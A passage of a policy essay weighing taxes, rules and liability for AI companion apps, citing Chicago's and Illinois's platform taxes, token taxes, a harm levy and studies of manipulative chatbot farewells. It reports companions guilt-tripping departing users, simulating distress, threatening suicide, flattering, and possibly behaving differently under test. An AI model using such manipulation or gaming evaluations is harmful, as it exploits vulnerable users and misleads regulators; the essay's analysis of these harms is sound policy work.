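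The other two claims are more about how Chicago designed its tax. NetChoice argues that the city has taxed an occupation without the state's permission. It also says that if every city copied the tax, companies would pay twice for the same person. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a student from New York at a Chicago university, who could count as a resident of both places. NetChoice also objects in passing, as an economist would, that the city says it is taxing the use of social media but doesn't calculate the tax from anyone's use.

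Chicago has asked the court to dismiss the case, and the next hearing is set for 8 December 2026. If the judge refuses, the case goes to trial. If the city wins, WTTW News expects NetChoice to appeal. Chicago kept its 2026 receipts in reserve in case it had to repay them, but the mayor's proposed 2027 budget would spend $66.2 million from the tax.

Maryland taxes gross revenue from digital advertising, and its tax court ruled against the tax in August 2026. The decision doesn't bind Illinois courts, but it is discouraging for Chicago. According to the law firm Kilpatrick (2026), the suits against the Chicago, Maryland and Washington taxes raise similar arguments.

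Illinois may face a further challenge over who bears its platform fee. Its law forbids platforms to recover the fee by charging Illinois users more or giving them fewer features, and Avalara notes that a court has already struck down a similar provision in Maryland's law. Such a ban has a drawback for a Pigouvian levy. Users who never see a higher price have no new reason to log off, so any change in behaviour would have to come from the company. In *3 New Taxes for the Digital Age*, Staats (2026), who heads a taxpayers' group and testified against the Illinois taxes, expects them to end up in court as well.

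### Tokens

A count of tokens rises with use, unlike a count of users. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies already charge many business customers by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper for a machine learning conference, defines a token tax as a surcharge on model use, collected at the point of sale. It argues that governments could enforce the tax through systems they would need anyway to oversee computing.

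Most supporters want token taxes for reasons unrelated to companions. Korinek and Lockwood expect AI to reduce income from work, the source of about three-quarters of federal tax revenue, and want taxes on consumption to replace some of the lost revenue. They would tax tokens in consumer chatbots but exempt those that businesses use in manufacturing or research, so that the tax doesn't build up at each stage of production. Their tax would apply to companion products, but also to a chatbot that helped someone with a tax return.

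Ramzanali's list of 34 AI taxes has similar aims. It includes taxes on AI revenue, tokens, "surveillance advertising", data centres, chips and layoffs. Some are meant to make companies bear the costs they impose on others, chiefly those that data centres impose on their neighbours. None of the headings mentions companions or time spent with a chatbot.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge major AI companies either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

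Character.AI may be too small for the bill to cover, but its figures show how the tax would work. Three per cent of its monthly revenue of about $5.3 million is $159,000, or 1.3 cents per user. If the government valued its tokens at their computing cost, about $6 million, 2% of that would be $120,000. The company would pay the larger amount, which is based on revenue, so longer conversations would not raise its tax until its tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its revenue.

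A fixed charge per token would follow use more closely. The table compares four charges on the two users from the earlier example, ignoring all thresholds. The second row assumes that both users subscribe, the third that both bring in Character.AI's average advertising revenue per minute, and the fourth that each conversation runs at 100 words a minute. The rate in the last row is invented.

| Monthly charge | Five minutes a month | Five hours a day |
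|---|---|---|
| Chicago's charge per user | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 15% of a $9.99 subscription | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Half of advertising revenue | 0.01 cents | 26 cents |
| 1 cent per 10,000 words | 0.05 cents | 90 cents |

How closely tokens track time still depends on engineering. A chatbot usually reprocesses the conversation before each reply. If every exchange adds 100 tokens and the model reprocesses all of them each time, a conversation of n exchanges uses 100 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. That is 5,500 for ten exchanges and 505,000 for a hundred, so a conversation ten times as long uses about 92 times as many tokens. (In practice, companies limit how much the model reprocesses.) A tax on all tokens processed would therefore rise faster than the length of the conversation, while a tax on the chatbot's replies alone would rise in proportion to it.

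Lawmakers would have to decide which tokens to count, and auditors would need a way to check the counts. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), doubts that governments can identify a single token. Different models do divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

A token tax could incidentally make one way of increasing engagement more expensive. Chai's chatbot drafted four replies to each message and showed the user only one, and a tax on every token generated would apply to all four. But the tax would also make it more expensive to have a second model check each reply for safety. And a company would owe less for an hour's conversation with a companion that wrote short, affectionate messages than for an hour with a tutor that explained its answers at length.

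## The case for taxing measured harm or harmful design

Popa-Wyatt would rather tax harm directly, objecting that the advertising taxes proposed by Romer, Acemoglu and Johnson can fail to reflect the harm they are meant to reduce. A platform's tax bill would fall if it earned less from adverts but promoted just as much harmful material, and would stay the same if it promoted more of it while its advertising revenue was unchanged. Romer could answer that a tax meant to change how companies earn money will eventually change what they promote.

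### The Digital Harm Levy

Popa-Wyatt (2026), in *Why the under-16 social media ban needs a price tag*, sets out a Digital Harm Levy for platforms in the UK. The tax rate would follow a platform's Harmful Content Exposure Rate:

exposure rate = impressions in harm categories ÷ all impressions

An impression is one item shown once to one user. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would define the harm categories. If 2 million of a platform's 100 million impressions fell into those categories, its exposure rate would be 2%, regardless of its revenue. The platform could lower the rate without removing anything, by ranking harmful material lower, slowing its spread or giving users better controls.

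In *'Polluter Pays'*, Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh prefer a levy to fines because fines come only after the harm and long appeals, and large companies can absorb them. They want outside auditors to calculate the exposure rate from internal data, much as financial auditors check accounts. Under Popa-Wyatt's timetable, regulators would first settle the audit standards. Platforms would then report their rates for twelve months without paying, and the levy would then become part of the Digital Services Tax. That tax takes 2% of what social media, search engines and online marketplaces earn from British users, according to the UK government's *Digital services tax review report*.

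Combining the two taxes could make the amount owed depend on revenue again. The exposure rate is the share of impressions that are harmful, while the harm presumably depends on how many harmful items people see. If the platform in the example added 100 million harmless impressions, its exposure rate would halve to 1%, though users would see as much harmful material as before. Its bill could then fall under a revenue tax whose rate rose and fell with the exposure rate. A fixed charge for each harmful impression would avoid this problem and be closer to Pigou's formula.

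Someone would still have to set the rate. Kazemi and Mihalcea (2023), in *Misinformation as Information Pollution*, propose a Pigouvian tax on misinformation but doubt that anyone can estimate its true cost. They would instead choose a target for reducing misinformation and set the tax to meet it, borrowing the approach from work on carbon taxes. This makes the rate easier to find but doesn't establish whether the target is worth the cost of reaching it.

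As evidence that platforms can measure exposure, Popa-Wyatt cites YouTube's Violative View Rate, an estimate of the share of video views that go to videos breaking YouTube's own rules. The exposure rate for Popa-Wyatt's levy would have the same form, but it would cover lawful but harmful material in categories that a regulator chooses. A platform with lenient rules could therefore have a low violative view rate and a high exposure rate.

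Outsiders can also test a platform without its data. The firm TrustLab simulates user searches and reports the proportion of harmful results, which it calls discoverability. *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, which TrustLab requested from the University of Michigan Center for Social Media Responsibility, identifies concerns about how to produce and interpret such figures. One difficulty is that the result depends on which searches the testers choose, and these may differ from people's real searches.

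### When the product writes the content

A companion company's own model writes each reply, usually for one reader, whereas a social media platform usually spreads harmful posts that someone else wrote. This makes the companion company's responsibility clearer, except perhaps on Character.AI, where users write the characters. But it also makes impressions a poor unit to count. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (*From Reliance to Overreliance*, 2026) point out that a single supportive reply can be appropriate, while a long run of replies that encourage someone to withdraw from other people may not be. Auditors would often have to judge whole conversations.

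They would also need new harm categories, because much of the criticism of companions concerns how they treat the user. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and made unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's wish to look after a relationship. Interviews with 16 volunteers can't show how common these patterns are, and a levy would need to be based on a pattern that auditors can count.

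### How companions respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) have already counted one such pattern in six popular companion apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, they had GPT-4o play the user, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges, and recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

Two of the authors then looked for six tactics in the replies: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physical restraint. They agreed almost perfectly about which replies were manipulative and left out the few on which they differed.

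| App | Manipulative replies | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included in the study because they expected it to behave differently. With Flourish, the figure is 31.2%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but no real users wrote the goodbye messages, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. Among the other five apps, Chai has the lowest rate, even though its developer published the method for making chatbots more engaging. The researchers tested Chai through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app. Even so, a company can evidently tune for engagement without making much use of manipulative goodbyes.

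The team then measured how much longer such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who got a neutral goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average. The reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people for 42 seconds, and one in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm kept them for 63. The most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept them for 98 seconds.

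Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Curiosity explained some of it after the "one more thing" reply. Anger led people to write more but did not account for how long they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. This fits the idea of an internality, since people stayed when they had meant to leave.

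However, if an hour of use does 50 cents of harm, as in the earlier worked example, 82 extra seconds do only about 1.1 cents of harm. A larger charge would have to be based on lasting effects such as guilt or dependence, which researchers can't measure in a single chat with an unfamiliar bot.

Companies already have a commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the arm-grabbing reply raised their stated intention to quit the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. The "one more thing" reply didn't raise it. A levy would therefore make the most difference for tactics that keep people talking without annoying them.

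De Freitas (2026) suggests in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the needier messages work because users who go to a companion for comfort also feel responsible for it when it appears distressed, which gives them two reasons to stay. De Freitas would keep features such as reliable availability and empathy, and remove simulated distress at parting, guilt appeals and talk of restraining the user. A levy on the features De Freitas would remove would tax a design choice without taxing warmth in general.

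### Tests for encouraging dependence

Other benchmarks cover much more than goodbyes. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours connected with companionship, and scores each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. All the models tested reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. The difficulty for a levy is that users of these products are paying for replies that reinforce companionship, and some of those replies do them good.

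*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is newer and specifies the harmful behaviours more narrowly. Its Emotional Dependence test lists twelve behaviours that a chatbot should avoid, including expressing love, using pet names, undermining the user's other relationships and encouraging teenagers to keep secrets from their parents. An AI model plays a user who pushes the chatbot towards the behaviour for up to six turns, and a second model judges whether it occurred. Ten current models avoided the behaviours in 35.0% of conversations on average. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided them in 59.7%.

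The models avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of the conversations that tested for it. A charge based on that behaviour would fall on nearly every product equally, so it would do little to reward better ones. The researchers warn that these are stress tests, so the failure rates don't indicate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use. They tested general models rather than finished companion apps, whose instructions and memory could change the results.

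Real conversations suggest that such measures can be poor proxies for harm. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 chat histories donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to emotional over-reliance in 63.2% of them, but visible harm connected with the chatbot in only 10.5%. The most common behaviours were sharing private details and treating the AI as though it had its own experiences. A levy on behaviours linked to over-reliance would apply to six times as many chat histories as a levy on visible harm. It would also charge a company for what its users do, which may partly reflect how lonely they were before they started using the product.

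The same objection applies to Popa-Wyatt's exposure rate. Revealing Reality's *DCMS Online Harm Feasibility study* (2025), written for the UK's culture department, cautions that counting assumed causes of harm does not reliably measure harm, because the same experience can help one person and hurt another. A count of harmful designs is therefore still a proxy for harm. Its advantage over revenue or tokens is that a company can reduce it by changing the design critics object to.

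### From a sample to a bill

Suppose each manipulative reply to a user's goodbye does 10 cents of harm, an invented figure, and a regulator charges an AI companion company for every goodbye its users send. The charge per goodbye is 10 cents multiplied by the share of goodbyes that get a manipulative reply. If a company's users send 10 million goodbyes a month and the true share is 30%, the company should pay 3 cents per goodbye, or $300,000 a month.

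The regulator has to estimate that share from a sample. With a random sample of n conversations and a true share p, the estimate will fall within this margin about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 200 conversations, the number De Freitas and colleagues collected from each app, the margin of error is 6.4 percentage points, so the bill could be from about $236,000 to $364,000. With 2,000 conversations, the range would narrow to between $280,000 and $320,000. These errors tend to even out over many months.

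Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so the regulator would probably use a classifier, a model that labels each reply as manipulative or not. Its mistakes don't even out. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured share is then 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p), which gives these monthly bills:

| True share | Correct bill | Measured share | Actual bill |
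|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 5.0% | $50,000 |
| 2% | $20,000 | 6.7% | $67,000 |
| 30% | $300,000 | 30.5% | $305,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | 56.0% | $560,000 |

The typical offender pays about the right amount because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. The company with a true share of 2% pays more than three times what it should, and a company that never manipulates anyone still owes $50,000. The incentive to improve is also too weak, since lowering the true share by one percentage point lowers the measured share by only 0.85 points.

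If the regulator knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them by subtracting 0.05 from the measured share and dividing the result by 0.85. But when manipulation is rare, a small mistake in the assumed error rates can make the bill very inaccurate. If the classifier flags 4% of harmless replies and the regulator believes it flags 5%, the company with a true share of 2% is billed about $8,500 instead of $20,000.

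Manipulative goodbyes are probably among the easier behaviours to classify, because the two coders agreed well, but dependence is harder. The automated judge in ImpactBench matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. If a classifier were right that often about both harmful and harmless conversations, a company whose true share of harmful conversations was 2% would get a measured share of 18%. On four of the benchmark's measures, pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time, so for some behaviours there may be no accepted answer to check a classifier against. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reran INTIMA with three judges instead of one, and all three gave different answers in only about 1.57% of judgments, though that figure excludes cases where two judges agreed and the third did not.

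### Training to the test

Companies would train their chatbots to do well on whatever the regulator measured, which is partly the purpose of the levy. If Replika's maker trained its companion to accept every goodbye gracefully, users could leave more easily. Flourish's result suggests this is feasible.

If the levy covers only how a companion responds to a goodbye, a company could move the taxed behaviour elsewhere. The companion could say a plain goodbye and send a plaintive notification an hour later, or start a cliffhanger before the user mentions leaving. It would have plenty of opportunity, since users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in the three chatbot datasets that De Freitas and colleagues examined, though more often in long ones. A broader test would leave fewer gaps, but it would have to include behaviours that are harder for classifiers and experts to judge.

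A badly chosen test could make companions worse. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark in Chinese and English, scores the substance of a companion's replies separately from their warmth, because a single empathy score rewards flattery. A company that paid less tax for a higher empathy score would have reason to make its companion more sycophantic.

Chatbots might also behave differently when tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users convincing but could not rule out that the models detected the test. Regulators could change the test conversations often and keep them secret. Sampling real conversations would be a better safeguard, if companies gave auditors access to them.

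### Taxing what a chatbot says

A levy on manipulative goodbyes would tax replies based on their content. Judges are especially suspicious of laws that single out speech this way, so the levy could be harder to defend in an American court than the social media taxes now facing lawsuits. Popa-Wyatt answers this objection for social media by arguing that people remain free to speak and platforms pay only for amplifying harmful speech. That argument doesn't help much with companions, because the company isn't amplifying anyone else's words. Kazemi and Mihalcea's point that a tax, unlike a ban, lets each company decide how to respond applies better to companions.

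The legal scholar Peter Salib develops that point into a constitutional argument in *The Pigouvian Constitution* (2021). American courts often ask whether a law is well tailored, meaning that its burden on a protected activity is proportionate to the harm it prevents. A ban does badly on this test because it stops valuable speech along with worthless speech. A tax equal to the social cost forbids nothing, so the government needs to measure only the harm and can leave speakers to judge the benefit. One of Salib's examples is a small fee on social media companies for each like or share that their algorithms generate for fake news.

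The argument depends on the tax matching the harm. A company that never manipulated its users but owed $50,000 a month because of classifier errors could fairly say its tax was not well tailored. Salib accepts that every estimate of social cost will contain errors, but thinks careful, good-faith estimates would satisfy the courts.

Salib also acknowledges that the Constitution bars the government from treating some effects of protected activity as harms, however precisely it prices them. Fake news damages reputations and misleads people into bad decisions, and the law already recognises both as harms. It is less clear that a government may count fondness for a chatbot, or guilt about leaving it, as a harm.

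Deception is probably the safest basis for a levy. Chen and Hiniker describe how the dating company Match Group sold subscriptions through notifications suggesting that someone was interested in the user, and became subject to a permanent Federal Trade Commission order restricting deceptive advertising. A companion that claims it will suffer if the user leaves makes a similar appeal. A levy confined to such claims would have a better chance in court than a levy on affection, but it would miss "one more thing", the reply that kept people talking longest.

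## The case for rules, liability or no levy

A regulator that can identify manipulative replies well enough to tax them could also forbid them, and most lawmakers who have acted on AI companions have chosen to forbid. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), reports that American states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and that 16 had passed one by the end of July. Some other opponents of a levy would let the courts deal with harm, and others doubt that companions need any special burden.

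### Approval before sale, recall after it

The most ambitious proposal would treat companions like medicines. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings policy brief, the legal scholar Bernstein (2026) proposes requiring companies to show before launch that a companion has working safeguards, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Because many companions are already on sale, Bernstein considers the power to recall them more urgent. A regulator could order a product off the market until its maker fixed it.

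Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because manufacturers know that the regulator could order them. Software makes recalls easier. Carmakers already correct some defects by remote update, and a companion company could disable a harmful feature the same way. A company whose product was rejected could fix it and reapply. More than a third of drug applications in the United States first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. To enforce the rules against foreign companies, Bernstein would have Apple and Google remove offending apps from their American stores.

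Like Belgroun and colleagues, Bernstein argues that a company acting alone would lose users to its rivals, but this argument supports a levy as much as a rule. Approval's advantage over a levy is that it shifts the burden of proof to the company. A government has to estimate the harm before it can set a levy, and JCOTS finds little evidence so far of general causal links between particular design features and emotional harm. That lack of evidence would probably lead to a low levy or none, whereas under an approval system it would keep the product off the market.

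But a company would find the evidence just as hard to produce. Showing that a companion doesn't displace friendships would require long trials with many users, which the largest companies could most easily afford. Recalls can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Bernstein acknowledges that some adults in intimate relationships with companions were very distressed when an update changed the companion's personality, and takes this as a reason to act before more people become attached.

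### Laws that list forbidden features

New York has gone furthest in regulating how companions behave. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that a law signed on 28 October bars a dozen features when a companion talks to someone under 18. From 1 January 2027, a companion may not tell a child that it has emotions or a real relationship with them, flatter them or encourage secrecy. The state attorney general can sue for damages or to have the chatbot shut down. Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) summarises the sponsor's memo, which describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users stop using them. De Freitas and colleagues found similar appeals to guilt in their study of goodbyes.

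California's new law focuses more on how companies test and configure their products. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). From July 2027, companies that admit children must assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, undergo independent audits and turn off long-term memory by default. OpenAI supported the law, which also limits how long minors can chat (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

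US Representative Becca Balint introduced the Addictive Design Act in July 2026. According to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), the features that companies could no longer offer to minors include typing bubbles, avatars, the use of personal information from earlier conversations, and conversations longer than two hours. A company could owe up to $5,000 for each affected minor, and up to $10 million for refusing to give data to researchers funded under the bill. The time limit seems to apply to each conversation, so a teenager could still have three 110-minute conversations in a day. The bill also treats requiring payment to continue a conversation as an addictive feature, so a company that passed on a levy by charging minors per message might be breaking the law.

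Australia's online safety law combines a general duty with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. In October, the House of Representatives amended the bill to cover chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and leads a child to depend on the chatbot instead of on other people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment doesn't stop children from using chatbots. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) confirms that the final law covers AI chatbots but doesn't mention the intimacy clause.

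These rules have two weaknesses that also affect a levy on harmful design. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by ABC News, thinks New York's law doesn't make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A ban on flattery also restricts what a chatbot can say, so it faces a free speech challenge. Bernstein expects such rules to survive because they regulate how a product works rather than what it expresses. That argument is easier to make for a time limit than for a ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings.

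The American rules also do little for adults. Under California's new law, a company that identifies and excludes minors must check ages and publish how it does so, but has almost no other duties. Character.AI's prospective buyer, which plans to run the platform without under-18s' accounts, would therefore avoid most of the new duties. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compare Australia's earlier safety code with the first New York and California companion laws and conclude that lists of specific risks are not enough. They would add a general duty of care, because companies have so much power over people who are attached to their products.

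### What rules leave in place

Popa-Wyatt objects that rules forbid certain conduct without changing what makes money. A platform that obeys every rule can still earn as much as before from any engagement the law allows. The objection also applies to companions, because none of the American rules above would stop a company from training its chatbot, as Chai did, to choose whichever reply keeps an adult talking.

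Popa-Wyatt cites Australia as evidence that bans fail. The country has barred under-16s from major social media platforms since December 2025. According to an evaluation in the medical journal *The BMJ*, 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months later, and a third had met no age check. Some attention had moved to less regulated services, including AI companions.

This is strong evidence against relying on age checks that companies barely carry out, but weaker evidence against rules in general. Children can get round an age limit by lying, but a rule against guilt appeals to users of any age would not depend on users' honesty. Three months is also a short time, and Australia has since tried to strengthen enforcement. A bill to do so passed the lower house on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*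 (2026). It would double the fines, as a critic of the ban notes in the Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026). The move towards companions is also a problem for a levy, because a tax on social media alone could push users towards untaxed chatbots.

Rules can also remove the profit from the conduct they prohibit. A penalty as large as the Addictive Design Act's maximum of $5,000 is meant to stop conduct rather than price it. Character.AI's average user brings in about $5.28 a year, so if that penalty applied, breaking the law for that revenue would be profitable only if the chance of a penalty were below about 0.1% a year.

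Popa-Wyatt's argument is most convincing for conduct that remains legal. Once a company has met the minimum standard, a rule gives it no reason to do better, but a levy on the remaining harm still gives it one.

### When a limit loses less than a tax

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) sets out the standard way economists compare a tax with a limit. A regulator that knew everything could reach the efficient amount of use with either one, but a real regulator must choose before it knows how much people value the use they would give up. A tax fixes the price of another hour and lets use vary, while a limit fixes the hours and lets their value vary. Either can be set wrong, and Weitzman worked out which mistake does more harm.

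In the earlier worked example, the regulator believes that after h hours the user values additional time at 3 − h dollars an hour, that each hour costs the provider $0.50, and that the harm at two hours is $0.50 an hour. It can therefore set either a levy of $0.50 an hour or a limit of two hours, and both give the same result if its beliefs are right.

Suppose instead that the user values every hour at 50 cents more than the regulator thought. The user should then spend more than two hours chatting, but how much more depends on how fast the harm rises. The table compares a gentle rise with a steep one. The loss is the value society misses each day because the user chats for too long or too little.

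| How fast hourly harm rises around two hours | Efficient use | Use under the levy | Loss under the levy | Loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 for each further hour | 2.4 hours | 2.5 hours | $0.006 | $0.100 |
| $4.00 for each further hour | 2.1 hours | 2.5 hours | $0.400 | $0.025 |

With the gentle rise, the levy is nearly perfect, while the limit cuts off 24 minutes of worthwhile use. With the steep rise, the limit is only six minutes too strict, while the levy allows 24 minutes of excess use that does much more harm than the levy charges for.

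Weitzman's general result, written for this case, is:

average advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here b is how fast the harm of another hour rises with use, c is how fast its value falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about that value. A tax does better than a limit when b is smaller than c, and worse when b is larger. The choice matters more when the regulator is more uncertain. The formula assumes that the regulator's error is unrelated to the harm. If the people who most want another hour are also the people it would hurt most, the formula understates the case for a limit.

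Suicide risk is the clearest case for a limit, and the right limit on replies that encourage suicidal thoughts is zero. The harm probably rises most sharply when someone in crisis gets such a reply instead of help, which could happen in the first ten minutes. A limit on hours would therefore help only if the risk itself jumped after long use. Using OpenAI's figures, Fraser and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. If it responded dangerously in one in a thousand of them, that would be over a thousand dangerous conversations a week. A charge for each would let the company decide how many were worth paying for. California instead requires a company that detects a credible and imminent threat to a child to alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

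Mild displacement of human company is closer to the first row of the table. An extra hour with a companion may mean one phone call fewer to a friend, and the third hour may be somewhat worse than the second, but there is no obvious point at which the harm rises sharply. The value of that hour also varies widely, and a regulator can't easily observe it. A two-hour limit would stop a housebound person whose third hour did much more good than harm, but would do nothing about someone who neglected a partner for 90 minutes every evening. If the harm is that gradual, a modest levy would cause a smaller loss than a time limit.

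### Paying after the harm

Supporters of liability would let courts set the price. If a company must pay for each harm it causes, it has the same reason to prevent harm as under a Pigouvian levy, and no regulator needs to predict how often harm will occur. The company's expected bill is:

expected damages = number of harms × share that lead to payment × payment per harm

Suppose a companion with 12 million users causes six deaths a year, and courts award $10 million for each. (The number of users is Character.AI's, and the other figures are invented.) If every family sues and wins, the company pays $60 million a year, or $5 per user. A safety change that prevented three of the deaths would save the company $30 million a year. A flat levy of $5 per user would raise the same $60 million, but the company would save nothing from the change until the government lowered the rate. Liability therefore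 suits harms that are rare, severe and traceable to one product.

Liability works less well when families don't sue or can't prove their case. If only a third of the deaths led to payment, the company would pay $20 million, and the same safety change would save it only $10 million. Courts could correct for this by tripling the damages, but they would need to know how many cases never reach them. Fraser and colleagues think serious incidents are probably underreported, because coroners and clinicians rarely record whether someone had been using a chatbot. They also caution that the known cases don't establish that chatbots generally cause such outcomes.

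The best-known companion case ended before a jury could put a value on the harm. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, sued the company in Florida. The judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by November the company faced five wrongful death suits, according to JCOTS. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws.

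No jury appears to have decided a companion case yet, so the closest precedents come from social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had become addicted to their platforms as a minor. Bernstein stresses that the verdict rested on defective design rather than on speech. Meta later agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by several American states, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). States can evidently sue over many harms together when each would be too small or too hard to prove alone.

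Australia's new law also lets individuals claim damages for harm from online services, including AI. In *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, argues that regulators' fines may not be enough to change how the largest companies behave, and that private lawsuits would hold them to account more directly.

Smaller companies, by contrast, may be unable to pay the awards against them. The winning bid for Character.AI's platform was a little over $32 million, which would cover three of the hypothetical $10 million awards. If a fourth award would bankrupt a company, it has little financial reason to prevent the harm that would lead to a fifth. Compulsory insurance would help, and so would a levy, since the government collects it while the company operates rather than years later.

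Courts are also poorly suited to small losses. If each of the 12 million users lost $10 worth of time with friends each year, the total would be $120 million, twice the cost of the six deaths, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $10. Liability also doesn't reward a company for the harm it prevents. Bernstein cites a study of students who used Replika in which 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A company that pays for deaths but gets no credit for lives saved may decide that its companion should avoid distressed users.

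### No special burden

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) favors giving families better tools. A parent could mark a device as belonging to a child, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that signal. Parents could also set time limits, restrict flattery or turn off rewards. ITIF supports disclosure of paid content, protocols for conversations about suicide and more public research. It opposes bans for all minors, age checks for every user and time limits set by the government.

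ITIF mainly argues that chatbots vary far more than cigarettes do. Every cigarette contains much the same harmful chemicals, but a chatbot feature that harms one child may help another. ITIF therefore rejects the comparison with tobacco that advocates of an attention tax often rely on. It adds that children can evade time limits by opening a second account, and that mandatory limits would probably face free speech lawsuits. The brief is about rules rather than taxes, but its point about variety applies to any levy that charges the same for every hour of use.

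Parental controls don't cover adults. Even for children, Bernstein replies that minors routinely get around such tools and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. ITIF and Bernstein also disagree about what users' preferences show. ITIF cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer flattering chatbots even when the chatbots give bad advice, and concludes that users are likely to most enjoy affirming language combined with safeguards. Bernstein cites what is probably the same study as evidence that flattery builds dependence. The preference alone can't settle the disagreement, because flattery that people enjoy could still cause an internality.

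ITIF also points out that companions are available at any hour, including when a lonely young person has nobody else to talk to. More than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. Fraser and colleagues add that companions often supplement human relationships rather than replace them, particularly during stress or bereavement. A levy that made companions more expensive would be hard to defend if the harm were small. People with few alternatives would probably cut back least and so pay the most.

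Under a correctly set levy, someone who valued the comfort at more than its full cost could keep it but would have to pay for it. Charging them is easier to justify if long use leaves people lonelier, as some of the research Bernstein cites suggests. If it doesn't, the levy could be a tax on relief from loneliness that the companion did not cause.

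## Does harm rise with time spent?

A tax on time makes sense only if more time does more harm. Evidence that companions are bad for people isn't enough to show this, because the harm might come from having a companion at all, however short the chats. Evidence that heavy users are unhappy isn't enough either, because unhappy people may chat more. Researchers therefore have to answer three questions: whether use harms people on average, whether each extra hour harms them further, and whether heavy users were already worse off before they started.

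Most of the studies measure loneliness, which technology companies often say chatbots can relieve. The studies report changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.10 standard deviations moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

### Trials that asked people to chat

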